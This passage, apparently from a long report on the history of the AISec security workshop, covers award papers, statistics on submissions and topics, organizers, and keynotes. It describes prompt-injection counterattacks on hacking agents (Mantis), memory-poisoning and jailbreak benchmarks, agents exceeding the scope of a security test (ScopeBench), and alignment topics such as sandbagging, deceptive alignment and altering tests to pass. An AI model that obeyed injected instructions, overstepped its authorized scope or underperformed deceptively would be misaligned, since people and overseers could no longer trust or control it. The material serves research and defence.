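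Different attackers need different combinations of qualities in a response. A model might answer a request for a dangerous recipe with confident nonsense. That violates the safeguards and would suit someone who wants to embarrass the company, but it is useless to someone who means to follow the recipe. A propagandist may not care whether the response is true. A high success rate in a jailbreak paper can therefore overstate the danger if the test counts every response that is not a refusal. On responses that three people had labelled, the team's automatic method improved on three existing ones by an average of 17% in F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms.

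### The 2026 awards

In 2026 the chairs and steering committee gave two paper awards, one for each half of the programme, and AISec also named two runners-up. All four papers are about language models or agents.

The winning paper on the use of AI for security was *Hacking Back the AI Hacker*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese. Attackers have begun to use agents that probe a network, read the responses and decide what to try next. Those responses are untrusted data for the agent, so the network's owner can put an injection in them. The team's system, Mantis, sets up decoy services that look easy to break into. When an agent attacks one, Mantis inserts instructions that either waste the agent's time or turn it against the attacker's own machine. In experiments first reported in 2024, Mantis worked more than 95% of the time.

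Pasquini had also led the work on *Neural Exec*, and Mantis relies on the same weakness. If developers ever find a complete defence against prompt injection, attackers could use it to protect their agents, and Mantis would stop working. Until then, attackers can adopt the partial defences that developers use. Striking back at an attacker's machine also raises legal problems, particularly if the attacker has taken over an innocent person's computer.

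*PromptLeaks*, by Kobe Sauwens and colleagues at KU Leuven, won the award for the security of AI. It assesses data leakage in guardrails, the filters that check a language model's inputs and outputs, and in tools that generate jailbreaks automatically.

The two runners-up are benchmarks. *Trojan Hippo Bench*, by Debeshee Das and colleagues including Wagner, Piet and Florian Tramèr, tests both attacks that persist in an agent's memory and defences against them. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in 2023 on a mock assistant with a simple store of notes.

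The other runner-up, *ScopeBench*, comes from the security company Dreadnode. Companies that hire testers to break into their systems state in the contract which machines the testers may touch. *ScopeBench* examines whether agents stay within such limits when under pressure to reach a goal. An agent that ignores them could break into a system whose owner never agreed to the test, even if no attacker had injected instructions and nobody had asked it to misbehave.

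## How much did the mix of papers and the number of submissions change?

The four papers honoured in 2026 were all about language models or agents, but three years earlier the programme had included just one paper on a language model. The workshop was also growing quickly, and in 2026 it accepted more papers than were submitted in any year up to 2018.

### Submissions and acceptances

A table in AISec's *Proceedings of the 2024 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2024) gives the figures for 2008, 2010 and 2012 to 2018. The chairs' welcome messages give those for 2009 and 2020 (both on ACM pages), 2011 (Rubinstein, 2011, in *Proceedings of the 4th ACM Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence*), 2019 (Afroz, Biggio and colleagues, 2019, in *Proceedings of the 12th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security*) and 2024. For the remaining years, the number of accepted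 papers is a count of those in the programme or proceedings, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 2009 | 24 | 10 | 42% |
| 2010 | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| 2011 | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| 2012 | 24 | 10 | 42% |
| 2013 | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| 2014 | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| 2015 | 25 | 11 | 44% |
| 2016 | 38 | 12 | 32% |
| 2017 | 36 | 11 | 31% |
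| 2018 | 32 | 9 | 28% |
| 2019 | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| 2020 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| 2021 | – | 17 | – |
| 2022 | – | 14 | – |
| 2023 | – | 21 | – |
| 2024 | 72 | 18 | 25% |
| 2025 | – | 24 | – |
| 2026 | – | 39 | – |

From 2008 to 2015, AISec received about 21 papers a year and accepted 49% of them. From 2016 to 2020, it received about 35 a year and accepted 30%. It published ten or eleven papers in a typical year of either period, so it became more selective only because submissions increased. The largest rise came in 2016, before the deep-learning session in Dallas. Submissions fell in 2020, the first year the workshop met online, but by 2024 they were two and a half times the 2020 figure.

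The programme began to grow in 2021, when *Proceedings of the 14th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (Carlini, Demontis and Chen, 2021) contained 17 papers. Because a one-day meeting has limited time for talks, by 2023 AISec was giving four papers a short "spotlight" talk and presenting all papers as posters. In 2026 there were eight spotlights, and 24 papers shared one 75-minute poster session. Papers without a talk still appear in the proceedings, and the organizers ask readers to regard them as equally important.

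The missing submission total for 2026 matters most, because without it we can't tell whether the workshop became easier to get into. If the workshop received 72 papers again, it accepted 54% of them, a higher share than in any year since 2013. If it accepted 25%, as in 2024, it received about 156. The true number is probably between 72 and 156. The July deadline may have brought in some papers that CCS had just rejected.

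The "overall acceptance rate" of 41% on ACM's web pages for the 2020 and 2024 proceedings is out of date, because it covers only the nine editions in ACM's table, the latest from 2018. Adding the other five editions with known figures gives 153 papers accepted out of 413, or 37%. Even that rate is a poor guide for anyone considering submitting now, since more than half of those editions took place before 2016.

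Position papers became less visible as the workshop grew. They made up two of the nine papers in 2008 and three of the ten in 2011. AISec still invites them, but the programmes from 2019 to 2025 had no session for them.

### Sorting the papers by subject

AISec's session titles are an unreliable record of its subjects, because the chairs rename and merge sessions to suit each year's papers. In 2025 a session called "Privacy, Unlearning, and Incident Reporting" included a paper on working out which language model had written a piece of code. A fixed set of groups makes the years easier to compare. The table below sorts the full papers of seven editions by title and, where one is available, abstract. Each paper goes into the first group that fits:

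1. Language models: the paper attacks, defends, tests or uses a large language model.
2. Detection: it concerns the detection or analysis of spam, phishing, malware, botnets or intrusions, including attacks on the detectors.
3. Privacy: it concerns the confidentiality of personal data, training data or a model. Federated learning, unlearning and model extraction belong here.
4. Attacks on other models: it concerns evasion, poisoning or backdoors in any other learning system, or defences against them.
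5. Other.

The 2008 list comes from Balfanz and Staddon (2008), in *Proceedings of the 1st ACM Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence*. The 2017 list comes from Thuraisingham, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Proceedings of the 10th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security*. The 2017 figures leave out three one- or two-page items from a "lightning round".

| Group | 2008 | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
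|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Detection | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Attacks on other models | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Other | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 11 | 14 | 21 | 18 | 24 |

The number of papers that involved language models rose from one of 21 in 2023 to four in 2024 and ten of 24 in 2025. Only *Neural Exec* attacked a language model in 2024. The other three papers that year used one as a tool: to write text that fools a classifier of opinions, to recognise the certificates of botnets, and to guess the names of hidden directories on a website. In 2025, eight of the ten were about the security, safety or privacy of the models themselves, up from one in each of the previous two years. This increase came two years after the paper on indirect prompt injection won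 the 2023 award.

The two exceptions in 2025 were the paper on code authorship and *LLM-CVX*, a method for measuring how well language models can exploit publicly catalogued software flaws.

The fall from seven to two in papers on attacks against other models is partly due to the sorting rule, which puts all language-model papers in a separate group, even if they are about attacks. Six of the ten language-model papers in 2025 were about prompt injection, jailbreaks or hidden text in documents that a model retrieves. Counting those six with the other attacks gives eight of 24 papers in 2025, compared with nine of 18 in 2024, six of 21 in 2023 and six of 11 in 2017. Attacks on learning systems have been a large part of the workshop throughout those years, and the main change in 2025 was the target. Image classifiers, the most common target in 2017, had nearly disappeared from the titles by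 2025.

The number of detection papers fell, but how steeply depends on how the rule classifies papers about attacking malware or phishing detectors, or defending them against such attacks. The rule counts these as detection, but they could equally well count as attacks on models. There were two in 2020, three in 2023 and one in 2024. Moving them would leave 4, 3, 2, 2, 2, 0 and 1 detection papers in the seven editions, a slow decline with no sudden drop after 2023.

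The privacy group has had five or six papers a year since 2022. It would have had seven in 2025 if the rule had not assigned a paper on unlearning in language models to the first group.

Other borderline cases make little difference to the pattern:

- The 2024 paper on botnet certificates is about detection as much as language models. Moving it would give three language-model papers and two on detection.
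- *E-PhishGEN* counts as detection, even if a language model writes its phishing emails.
- Two papers, from 2022 and 2023, fooled systems that recognise people by their pulse or by the way they walk. They count as attacks on models, but someone interested in logins might put them under "other".
- *Utility-preserving Federated Learning* (2023) was in that year's privacy session, and counts as privacy here, although it is mostly about keeping a shared model accurate.
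- A 2022 paper on attacks against text classifiers is not a language-model paper under this rule, because the systems it protects sort text and do not write it.

With so few papers, a single one can shift a group's share by four to eleven percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring years mean little. The table has no data between 2008 and 2017, so it doesn't show when attacks on models overtook detection. It also covers only accepted papers, and a committee with more experts on language models might accept more papers about them even if submissions had not changed.

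### What the organizers asked for

Each year's call for papers lists topics, but authors may submit work on anything related. The list is therefore better evidence of what the organizers hoped to attract than of what they would accept. The table follows some of the topics through four calls.

| Topic | 2016 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and phishing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
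| Design and analysis of CAPTCHAs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Differential privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning in games | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Botnet detection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Security of deep learning or AI systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model confidentiality | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse of AI, such as automated hacking and deepfakes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security of AI agents | No | No | Yes | Yes |
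| Deceptive alignment and scalable oversight | No | No | No | Yes |

AISec 2016 listed 28 topics, five of them under a special heading for machine learning and security "at massive scale". The organizers explained that companies such as Google, Amazon and Splunk were using learning systems on very large datasets, and that this might solve some security problems and create others. One 2017 paper, on detecting intrusions in cloud services, fit the theme well. By 2024 the heading was gone, and only "big data analytics for security" remained from it.

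The 2024 list had 29 topics, including the misuse of AI and the "safety and ethical issues of Generative AI". The organizers made only two changes in 2025, adding "securing AI agents" and removing methods for generating training and test sets. Yet the papers they accepted that year included a new dataset for training language models on cyber security and a method for benchmarking the models' hacking ability.

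In 2026 the organizers rewrote much of the list. It grew to 35 topics, ten of them under a new heading, "AI Safety and Trustworthiness". Several of the ten come from research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One is specification gaming, where a system satisfies the wording of its goal but not the purpose, for example by altering the tests it is supposed to pass. Another is scalable oversight, which means ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check. The list also includes deceptive alignment, where a model behaves as intended during training while having other goals, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

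In these topics, the opponent can be the model itself. In the Berkeley group's taxonomy, and in nearly all the AISec research that followed it, the opponent is a person outside the system who tampers with its training data or inputs, but a model can sandbag without any such person. Security researchers' habit of planning for an intelligent opponent may still be useful here, but some of their usual assumptions will not hold. For instance, a spammer normally cannot read the filter's training data, but a deceptive model might have been trained on published descriptions of the tests it will face.

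The organizers listed agents as a topic in 2025, when no accepted paper had "agent" in its title, and in 2026 three of the four honoured papers were about agents. Differential privacy had likewise been on the list for years before many papers arrived. It is too early to say whether the safety heading will also be followed by more papers on its subject. The honoured paper closest to that heading is *ScopeBench*, on whether agents respect the limits of a security test, and it fits the entry on containing autonomous agents better than the one on deception. In 2023, before the heading existed, AISec published a paper by Md Asifur Rahman and Sarra Alqahtani on a way to keep a program that learns by trial and error from taking unsafe actions.

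The organizers were slow to reflect deep learning and language models in their calls for papers. The 2016 topic list did not mention deep learning, which had its own session the next year. The introductions to the 2024 and 2025 calls still described the widespread adoption of deep learning as "recent". The 2026 introduction finally named large language models, which had been the subject of ten papers the year before. No list from these four years names prompt injection, although it fits under broader entries such as "adversarial learning".

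The workshop is slow to drop old topics from its list. A paper in 2008 was about CAPTCHAs, and another in 2017 broke audio CAPTCHAs with ordinary speech-recognition software. Judging by their titles, none of the papers from 2019 to 2025 was about CAPTCHAs, but the topic was still listed in 2026. So was spam, now in a joint entry with phishing, which was the subject of papers in 2022, 2023 and 2025. Keeping an old topic does the organizers no harm, while removing it might discourage an author who still works on it.

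They did remove user authentication from the list in 2026, although there had been two papers on it in 2020 and one each in 2022, 2023 and 2025. They also removed "learning in games", which had been on the list for at least ten years. The chairs' welcome messages of 2019, 2020 and 2024 had named learning in games as a typical subject of the workshop, in nearly identical words, along with "malware, spam, and intrusion detection". By 2024 that description fitted the accepted papers badly.

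### The 2026 programme and its rules

Earlier editions grouped papers into three or four technical sessions, except in 2025, when there were two. In 2026 the organizers divided all the papers by subject, with 15 on AI for security in the morning and 24 on the security of AI in the afternoon.

The morning's 15 papers were 38% of the total. Sorted the same way, earlier editions had roughly four such papers out of 18 in 2024 (22%) and seven out of 24 in 2025 (29%). The share of papers on using AI for security work therefore seems to have partly recovered, even after papers on malware and intrusions had become rare. Part of the rise may come from how the organizers divided the papers. They put *ScopeBench* in the morning, presumably because its agents do security testing, but it evaluates whether those agents behave safely and could just as well have gone in the afternoon. The morning's winning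 paper, on turning prompt injection against hostile agents, also fits both halves.

The rules for choosing spotlights and award winners also changed. In 2025 the organizers chose spotlights by review score and novelty, and the reviewers picked one best paper from all the submissions. In 2026 the organizers chose spotlights for their likely impact and importance to people at AISec, and the two award winners had to come from the eight spotlights. Giving one award to each half ensures that work using AI in security gets some recognition, when it might otherwise lose out to the larger group.

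AISec also accepted benchmark papers as a separate category for the first time in 2026. Their authors must share the benchmark when they submit, and the organizers reject the paper without review if the link does not work. Sharing code or data is encouraged but optional for other kinds of paper. The stricter rule makes sense because a benchmark is of little use to anyone who cannot run it. Sharing it also lets reviewers look for flaws in the tests before other researchers rely on the scores. Authors were already writing such papers before the category existed, as the 2025 papers on hacking benchmarks and jailbreak evaluation show.

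The other new rule requires every submission to include a paragraph on whether the authors used generative AI tools and how much, even if they used none. The paragraph does not count towards the page limit. Authors may use such tools to write code, generate data or help with the text, within ACM's general policies. Reviewers must also declare their use, and the organizers warned them that giving any part of a submission to an AI tool could breach the confidentiality of the review. The rule relies largely on honesty, because a false statement that no AI was used is hard to disprove.

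## Who connected the security and machine learning communities?

AISec's founders wanted security and AI researchers to work together more closely. Later chairs chose each edition's topics, reviewers and keynote speakers, so their careers are good evidence of how the workshop tried to reach both fields.

### Chairs who overlapped

The listed editors of the proceedings are not always the workshop's chairs. According to dblp, Jay Ligatti and Xinming Ou edited the 2020 volume, but they were running CCS as a whole that year. The chairs of each workshop also write a short summary for the main CCS proceedings, and Sadia Afroz, Nicholas Carlini and Ambra Demontis wrote the one for AISec 2020. The 2019 summary, *AISec'19*, by Afroz, Biggio and colleagues (2019), has five authors, while that year's proceedings have seven editors.

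The table lists the chairs where a workshop introduction or summary identifies them, and the editors otherwise. Its sources are *Chairs' introduction and welcome to AISec 2016*, by Freeman, Mitrokotsa and Sinha (2016), for 2016; the ACM summary for 2022; *AISec '23*, by Pintor, Tramèr and Chen (2023), for 2023; and dblp's list of workshop summaries for 2025.

| Year | Names | Role | Also listed the year before |
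|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Balfanz, Staddon | Chairs | – |
| 2009 | Balfanz, Staddon | Editors | Both |
| 2010 | Greenstadt | Editor | None |
| 2011 | Yan Chen, Cárdenas, Greenstadt, Rubinstein | Editors | Greenstadt |
| 2012 | Yu, Venkatakrishnan, Kapadia | Editors | None |
| 2013 | Nelson, Dimitrakakis, Shi | Chairs | None |
| 2014 | Dimitrakakis, Mitrokotsa, Rubinstein, Ahn | Editors | Dimitrakakis |
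| 2015 | Ray, Wang, Ren, Dimitrakakis, Mitrokotsa, Sinha | Editors | Dimitrakakis, Mitrokotsa |
| 2016 | Freeman, Mitrokotsa, Sinha | Chairs | Mitrokotsa, Sinha |
| 2017 | Thuraisingham, Biggio, Freeman, Miller, Sinha | Editors | Freeman, Sinha |
| 2018 | Afroz, Biggio, Elovici, Freeman, Shabtai | Editors | Biggio, Freeman |
| 2019 | Afroz, Biggio, Carlini, Elovici, Shabtai | Chairs | All but Carlini |
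| 2020 | Afroz, Carlini, Demontis | Chairs | Afroz, Carlini |
| 2021 | Carlini, Demontis, Yizheng Chen | Editors | Carlini, Demontis |
| 2022 | Demontis, Xinyun Chen, Tramèr | Chairs | Demontis |
| 2023 | Pintor, Tramèr, Xinyun Chen | Chairs | Tramèr, Xinyun Chen |
| 2024 | Pintor, Xinyun Chen, Jagielski | Editors | Pintor, Xinyun Chen |
| 2025 | Pintor, Jagielski, Jia | Chairs | Pintor, Jagielski |

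Some of the editors were CCS officials, such as Gail-Joon Ahn in 2014 and Bhavani Thuraisingham in 2017. The three editors from 2012 don't appear in any other year, and one of them, Ting Yu, was a chair of CCS, so the AISec chairs that year were probably other people.

From 2014 to 2025, every edition had at least one chair from the year before. Ten people chaired for exactly three years in a row, and one of these runs began every year from 2013 to 2020. For example, 2020 was Afroz's third year, Carlini's second and Demontis's first. This looks like a deliberate rotation, in which new chairs learn the job from people who have already done it. It may help explain why the call for papers changed so little before 2026, since someone always had the previous year's text.

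### Berkeley, Cagliari and industry

Several chairs and editors came from the University of California, Berkeley. Blaine Nelson and Benjamin Rubinstein had worked on the Berkeley group's taxonomy and its poisoning attacks. Carlini studied there under David Wagner but moved to Google before he chaired AISec. Yizheng Chen worked with Wagner on detecting model extraction. Afroz had written with members of the Berkeley group about malware that changes over time.

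The list included someone from the University of Cagliari, in Italy, for nine editions in a row: Battista Biggio from 2017 to 2019, Demontis from 2020 to 2022, and Maura Pintor from 2023 to 2025. Members of the two groups had worked together well before this. In 2012, Biggio and Nelson published a paper with Pavel Laskov on poisoning support vector machines. It was one of the best-known early collaborations between future AISec chairs, and it appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, rather than at AISec. ICML gave it a Test of Time Award ten years later, according to RAID's *Full Program* (2025).

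Other chairs brought experience of attacks on working systems. David Freeman worked at LinkedIn, which had to deal with spammers and fake accounts. In 2016, Freeman's first year as chair, AISec asked for papers on machine learning "at massive scale", although that may be a coincidence. Brad Miller, an editor in 2017, was still reviewing papers in 2023, when AISec listed Miller's employer as Twitter. Yuval Elovici and Asaf Shabtai, who served in 2018 and 2019, were at Ben-Gurion University in Israel.

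The later chairs are harder to assign to one field. For each of seven chairs, the table lists one earlier publication from each field and something the chair did during or after their time in the role. IEEE S&P (the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy), USENIX Security and AsiaCCS are security conferences, and ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR are machine learning conferences.

| Chair | Years listed | Earlier security work | Earlier machine learning work | During or after |
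|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson | 2013 | AsiaCCS 2006 | ICML 2012 | Co-wrote a textbook on adversarial machine learning |
| Biggio | 2017–2019 | AISec 2013 | ICML 2012 | IEEE S&P 2018 |
| Carlini | 2019–2021 | IEEE S&P 2017 | ICML 2018 | NeurIPS 2020, CCS 2025 |
| Xinyun Chen | 2022–2024 | AsiaCCS 2021 | ICLR 2017 | ICLR 2024 |
| Tramèr | 2022–2023 | USENIX Security 2016 | ICLR 2018 | Associate chair, IEEE S&P 2026 |
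| Pintor | 2023–2025 | USENIX Security 2019 | NeurIPS 2021 | AISec 2023 |
| Jagielski | 2024–2025 | IEEE S&P 2018 | NeurIPS 2020 | CCS 2025 |

All seven had published in both fields before the years shown, so chairing AISec cannot have introduced them to the second field. They were more likely chosen as chairs because they already knew both. Biggio is a partial exception because the security publication in the table is an AISec paper, so writing for the workshop may have mattered more in that case than chairing it.

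Several people involved in AISec later held influential positions. RAID describes Biggio as a regular area chair, who oversees the review of a group of papers, at both NeurIPS and IEEE S&P. AIScholar's *2026 47th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy* (2026) lists Florian Tramèr and Katerina Mitrokotsa, who was an AISec chair ten years earlier, as associate chairs. This is weak evidence that AISec helped their careers, because successful researchers often hold such roles anyway.

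Many of the organizers also knew one another from earlier research. Demontis, Pintor, Matthew Jagielski, Biggio and Alina Oprea worked together on the 2019 USENIX Security paper *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* Only Biggio had helped to organize AISec by then. Demontis became a chair in 2020, Pintor and Jagielski followed later, and Oprea gave a keynote in 2024. Arunesh Sinha, who served from 2015 to 2017, had written a survey of the field with Nicolas Papernot, the keynote speaker in 2018. The chairs seem to have recruited partly from people they had already worked with.

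### The reviewers

The reviewing committee had 60 members in 2023, 122 in 2024 and about 140 in 2026, not counting the chairs. In 2024 the reviewers outnumbered the 72 submissions. If each submission received three reviews, the average reviewer read fewer than two papers.

Some past authors have stayed involved by reviewing. AISec's list of the 2024 committee includes Laskov, Konrad Rieck and Luis Muñoz-González, who worked on poisoning between 2010 and 2017. It also includes Julien Piet and Sizhe Chen, who published on jailbreaks and prompt injection at the next edition. Jagielski reviewed papers in 2023, before joining the organizers. But most reviewers do not stay long, and only 14 of the 60 from 2023 were on the committee again in 2026.

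Reviewers' affiliations suggest that the security community is better represented at AISec than the machine learning community. In 2026, the workshop listed eight reviewers from CISPA, a German research centre for information security, and eight from Microsoft. It listed three from the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, which specialises in machine learning, one from Google DeepMind, and none from OpenAI or Anthropic. Affiliation is only a rough guide to what someone works on, since a researcher at a security centre may mainly train neural networks.

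Since 2024, AISec has publicly recognized its most helpful reviewers. In 2026 it replaced its single list of "top reviewers" with several distinctions, calculated by a program that the organizers published. Public recognition gives reviewers some credit for normally anonymous work and may help a workshop with a large committee get careful reviews.

### The keynote speakers

Chairs can choose keynote speakers more freely than papers, which they must select from submissions. Invited speakers before 2023 included Christopher Clifton and Carl Landwehr in 2008, J. D. Tygar in 2010 and Papernot in 2018. The table covers the 11 keynotes from 2023 to 2026 and is based on the biographies and abstracts on the workshop's sites.

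| Year | Speaker | Employer | Background | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Carmela Troncoso | EPFL | Privacy engineering | Decentralized learning can weaken privacy |
| 2023 | Mikel Rodriguez | Google DeepMind | Computer vision, testing AI systems by attacking them | New abilities of AI assistants bring new risks |
| 2023 | Mario Fritz | CISPA | Machine learning and security | Deepfakes, and language models inside applications |
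| 2024 | Alina Oprea | Northeastern University | Security, including nine years at RSA Laboratories | Adapting a language model creates new risks |
| 2024 | Lea Schönherr | CISPA | Security of speech recognition and generative models | Misuse of generative AI, and attacks on it |
| 2024 | Giovanni Cherubin | Microsoft | Doctorate in machine learning and cyber security | Choose the threats before the privacy defence |
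| 2025 | Nicole Nichols | Palo Alto Networks | Electrical engineering, machine learning security | A research plan for securing agents |
| 2025 | Eugene Bagdasarian | University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google | Attacks on AI systems in use | Contextual integrity for agents |
| 2025 | Katherine Lee | OpenAI | Language models and what they memorize | Machine unlearning |
| 2026 | Boris Köpf | Microsoft | Security and formal verification | Information-flow control for agents |
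| 2026 | Alexandra Dmitrienko | University of Duisburg-Essen | Software and systems security | People trust AI more than its security justifies |

Five speakers worked at universities or public research centres, five at companies, and Bagdasarian at both. More came from security than from machine learning, though several had worked in both for years. At least five already had a connection with AISec. Fritz and Oprea had published there, and Schönherr, Cherubin and Nichols were reviewers in the year they spoke. Rodriguez and Lee are better examples of speakers who brought experience from outside the workshop's usual participants.

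Speakers often addressed subjects before they became common in the papers. In 2023 Rodriguez and Fritz both discussed the security of AI assistants, still a rare subject in the papers. Rodriguez expected the risks to grow as assistants gained memory, learned to use tools and made longer plans. In 2025 Nichols and Bagdasarian spoke about agents, a year before agents became prominent among the honoured papers.

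Some speakers questioned popular defences. Troncoso criticized decentralized learning, in which participants exchange models directly instead of through a central server. Troncoso argued that it gives less protection than federated learning and more opportunities to attack, even though it sounds more private because no single organization collects everything. In a federated system, cryptography can ensure that the server receives only a combined total. Without such protection, a participant in a decentralized system receives its neighbours' individual models and can search them for private data, as a dishonest server might.

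Oprea and Dmitrienko described defences and improvements that create new weaknesses. Most developers cannot afford to train a large language model, so they adapt an existing one by training it further on their own data or connecting it to a collection of documents. Oprea presented an attack on the privacy of the extra training data and another that poisons the documents. Dmitrienko discussed giving a model security advice while it writes code, which can make the code safer, or less safe if someone tampers with the source of the advice. Dmitrienko also showed that changing certain parts of a model can disable its safeguards.

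Schönherr pointed out that methods from earlier research on adversarial examples do not carry over easily to generative models. One of Schönherr's proposals protects the prompt instead of the model, because a company's carefully written prompt may be a trade secret. It obfuscates the prompt, rewriting it so that it still works nearly as well but no longer reveals the original text.

Nichols presented the results of a meeting that Palo Alto Networks had organized with two other American bodies, the research funder Schmidt Sciences and the policy institute RAND. Participants from companies and universities defined agents by what they can do, explained how each capability affects security, and listed research tasks. Nichols wanted the field to move from describing the dangers to working on solutions.

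### Two ways to control an agent

Bagdasarian and Köpf proposed solutions that accept that an agent's language model may follow an attacker's instructions. Both leave the final decision to ordinary software, which those instructions cannot override, but they differ in how that software decides what to allow.

Bagdasarian's proposal uses contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. On this theory, sharing information is acceptable if it follows the norms of the situation in which the information was first given. A laboratory may send a patient's test results to the patient's doctor, but sending them to the patient's employer would violate those norms. To judge whether sharing is acceptable, one has to know the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared.

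This suits agents because they do many different jobs. A rule such as "never reveal a passport number" would prevent an agent from booking an international flight, but letting the agent reveal the number at any time would be dangerous. Bagdasarian's system therefore makes new rules for each task.

1. A language model works out the context from sources the system trusts, such as the user's request.
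2. It writes restrictions on the tools and data the agent may use for that task.
3. A separate program, the policy engine, checks each action against the restrictions and blocks any that break them.

If a user asks an agent for a flight to Rome, the rules might let the agent read the user's calendar and send a passport number to the airline, but not open medical records or write to anyone else. If a travel site contains hidden instructions to email the calendar to a stranger, the agent may try to obey, but the policy engine will block the message.

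The policy engine always enforces its rules the same way, but a language model wrote those rules and may have made a mistake. The rules might give the agent access to the whole mailbox when it needs only one booking confirmation. The system must also keep untrusted text out of the first step, or an attacker could influence the rules. Bagdasarian listed four open problems: deciding which parts of the context to trust, writing better policies, identifying people's norms, and handling unclear contexts.

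Köpf proposes information-flow control, which relies on labels for confidentiality and trustworthiness. Keeping these labels correct is the difficult part when an agent combines material. In this example, Ana's agent has three sources.

| Source | Who may see it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Ana and Ben | Yes |
| Team calendar | Ana, Ben and Carla | Yes |
| Public web page | Anyone | No |

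If the agent writes a note based on all three sources, only Ana and Ben may see it, because only they are allowed to see every source. The system can therefore send the note to Ben but not to Carla. The note is also untrusted, because even one untrusted source can affect its contents. Another rule might forbid using untrusted data to decide whether to make a payment. The agent then could not pay an invoice just because the note contains a recommendation to do so, even a sensible one.

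These rules do not depend on recognising an attack, so a cleverly worded injection has no advantage over a crude one. But labels can spread too far. Anything a model writes after reading an untrusted page may reflect that page, so a cautious system has to treat all of it as untrusted. After one web search, the agent might be unable to make any payment. A common remedy is to have a second model, with no access to tools, read the page instead of the main model and return only a short answer of a fixed type, such as a date or a yes or no. The answer may still be false, but it cannot contain new instructions.

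The two approaches would fail in different cases. Suppose Ana wants to send her medical history to a new specialist. If the label on the history permits only Ana and her family doctor to see it, information-flow control will block the message until someone with the right authority changes the label. A system based on contextual integrity could recognise the request as an ordinary referral and allow it, but it might also mistake an impostor's message for one from a real specialist. A developer could combine the two, using contextual norms to decide which flows are appropriate and labels to enforce those decisions on the agent.

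Both proposals apply old ideas from outside machine learning, one from the philosophy of privacy and the other from computer security, to problems that language models created. The founders had hoped AISec would feature such work. But Köpf and Bagdasarian were developing these ideas before AISec invited them, so the workshop only gave their proposals an audience.

### How much credit does AISec deserve?

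The same problem affects most claims about the workshop's influence. Its chairs were already working in both fields, and several of its best-known papers were already public, so anyone following these subjects could have read the work without knowing that AISec existed. Greshake and colleagues posted their work on indirect prompt injection nine months before the 2023 workshop. Carlini and Wagner's tests of ten detectors were online by May 2017, about six months before the workshop in Dallas. The experiments behind *Hacking Back the AI Hacker* were public two years before the paper won its award in 2026.

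Ideas in AISec papers may also have started elsewhere. The Berkeley group described the "Boiling Frog" attack, a form of gradual poisoning, at AISec in 2011, but had published it two years earlier in *Antidote*, a paper at an internet measurement conference. dblp lists a poster at CCS 2025 that extends the attack.

Other meetings on the same subjects were growing too. By 2025 the main CCS programme had at least ten sessions called "Machine Learning and Security". CCS also scheduled a workshop on human-centred AI privacy and security for the same day as AISec, after the three related workshops earlier in the week. In July 2023, four months before AISec gave its award to the prompt injection paper, researchers in computational linguistics proposed their own special interest group on security. The group held its first workshop in August 2025, according to ACL's *The First Workshop on LLM Security*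 (2025). That December, EurIPS's *Foundations of Language Model Security* (2025) invited researchers to look for the root causes of attacks on language models instead of collecting more examples.

Some of these meetings involved people from AISec. Fritz helped organize the 2025 CCS workshop on deepfakes. Edward Raff, a frequent AISec author, co-edited PMLR's proceedings of the *Conference on Applied Machine Learning for Information Security* (2025). Lorenzo Cazzaro, one of AISec's top reviewers in 2024 and 2025, announced a new workshop on AI in working security systems, planned for Rome in September 2026 (Cazzaro, 2026, *Workshop on Real-world AI Security and Engineering for Cybersecurity Systems*). For an AI security event in June, Stanford Security Lab (2026) listed Tramèr as chair of a session that included a talk on indirect prompt injections found on real websites.

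AISec may have helped these people meet and learn how to run such events. It is just as possible that the field had a few hundred active members, and any new event would have drawn on the same people. The widespread use of language models after 2022 would have created demand for such meetings anyway.

AISec's claim to have connected the two communities is strongest for its early years. When it began, researchers studying attacks on learning systems had few regular places to present their work, and the 2007 NIPS workshop did not become an annual event. AISec offered a yearly meeting, a permanent record and reviewers who understood the problem. Since about 2017 researchers have had many more choices, so the workshop's absence would probably have made less difference. Over the whole period, the evidence suggests that AISec maintained existing connections rather than creating most of them.

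### Telling cause from selection

One way to test whether AISec connected the two communities would be to compare teams whose papers were narrowly accepted with teams whose papers were narrowly rejected. Small differences in review scores are partly luck, so the two groups should be similar. If the accepted teams later published more often in their second field, or found more co-authors there, the workshop would be a likely cause. Comparing AISec authors with other researchers would not settle the question, because people who submit to a workshop on both fields are already interested in both. The organizers would have to supply the review scores, which are confidential.

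Even then, the sample would be small. Five papers on each side of the acceptance cutoff every year would give 50 accepted and 50 rejected teams over ten editions. If 20% of the rejected teams later published in the other field, the figure for accepted teams would have to reach about 46% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. The study could easily miss a smaller but worthwhile effect. Some rejected authors may also have attended the workshop, or presented the same paper at a similar one, which would make any difference harder to find.

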